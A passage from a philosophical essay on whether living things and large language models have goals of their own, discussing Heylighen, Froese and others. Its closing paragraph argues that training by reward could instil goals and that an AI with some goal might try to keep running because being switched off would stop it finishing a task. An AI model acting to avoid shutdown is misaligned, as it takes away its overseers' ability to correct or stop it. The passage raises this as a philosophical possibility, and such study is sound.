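A natural reply is that the goal and the physical organisation are the same thing described in two ways. Heat can burst a balloon even though the motion of molecules fully explains the bursting, and the heat can't be removed while the motion stays. If having a goal is like this, a second bacterium with the same organisation, surroundings and history couldn't lack the goal. The Participation Criterion rules this reply out in advance, which is a reason to doubt the criterion. The reply works well for the claim that an organism tends to stay alive. It works less well for the claim that staying alive is good for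 the organism, because the bacterium's chemistry explains its swimming equally well whether or not survival benefits it. Perhaps we should accept that the goodness of survival doesn't cause anything, just as the goodness of a chess move doesn't cause the piece to move.

Froese and colleagues prefer to look for a physical effect. They suggest that when meaning influences what an organism does, the processes in its body become less predictable, and that researchers could measure this as a rise in entropy. The idea, which they call speculative, requires that some events in the body are not fully determined by earlier ones. Heat and many other things also make bodily processes less predictable, so a rise in entropy would be weak evidence of a purpose unless researchers could rule out the other causes.

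### The comparison with language models

Heylighen uses his account of living things to argue that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have no goals of their own. A model doesn't produce its own parts, and if its electricity failed, it would stop without doing anything to restore the supply. The data centre's staff and equipment maintain the supply, and this maintenance plays no part in the model's answers. He concludes that such a model has acquired preferences from people but nothing can go well or badly *for* it, so it has no feelings either. He thinks a robot body wouldn't be enough to change this, because it is made of inert material that doesn't need constant rebuilding. Bekkers and Ciaunica likewise call AI "at best a functional mimic". Chandaria and colleagues show how much such conclusions depend on the theory behind them. In their illustrative calculations, the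 probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions, and they warn that this isn't an empirical estimate.

One reply is that training can select for goals, as evolution did. Heylighen compares reinforcement learning, in which feedback strengthens successful responses and weakens others, to natural selection. If selection could give *E. coli* a tendency to follow signs of food, training might give a model a lasting tendency towards whatever earned it reward, even though the model doesn't maintain itself. Heylighen answers that people select AI for its usefulness to them, so it has no reason to develop a drive to survive or dominate. But that is about which goals training is likely to produce, and doesn't show that it can't produce any. A system with some other goal might also try to keep running as a means to it. Heylighen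 thinks such scenarios assume an impossible amount of calculation, because no real system could work through all the consequences of its actions. But a system wouldn't need to do that to recognise that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off.
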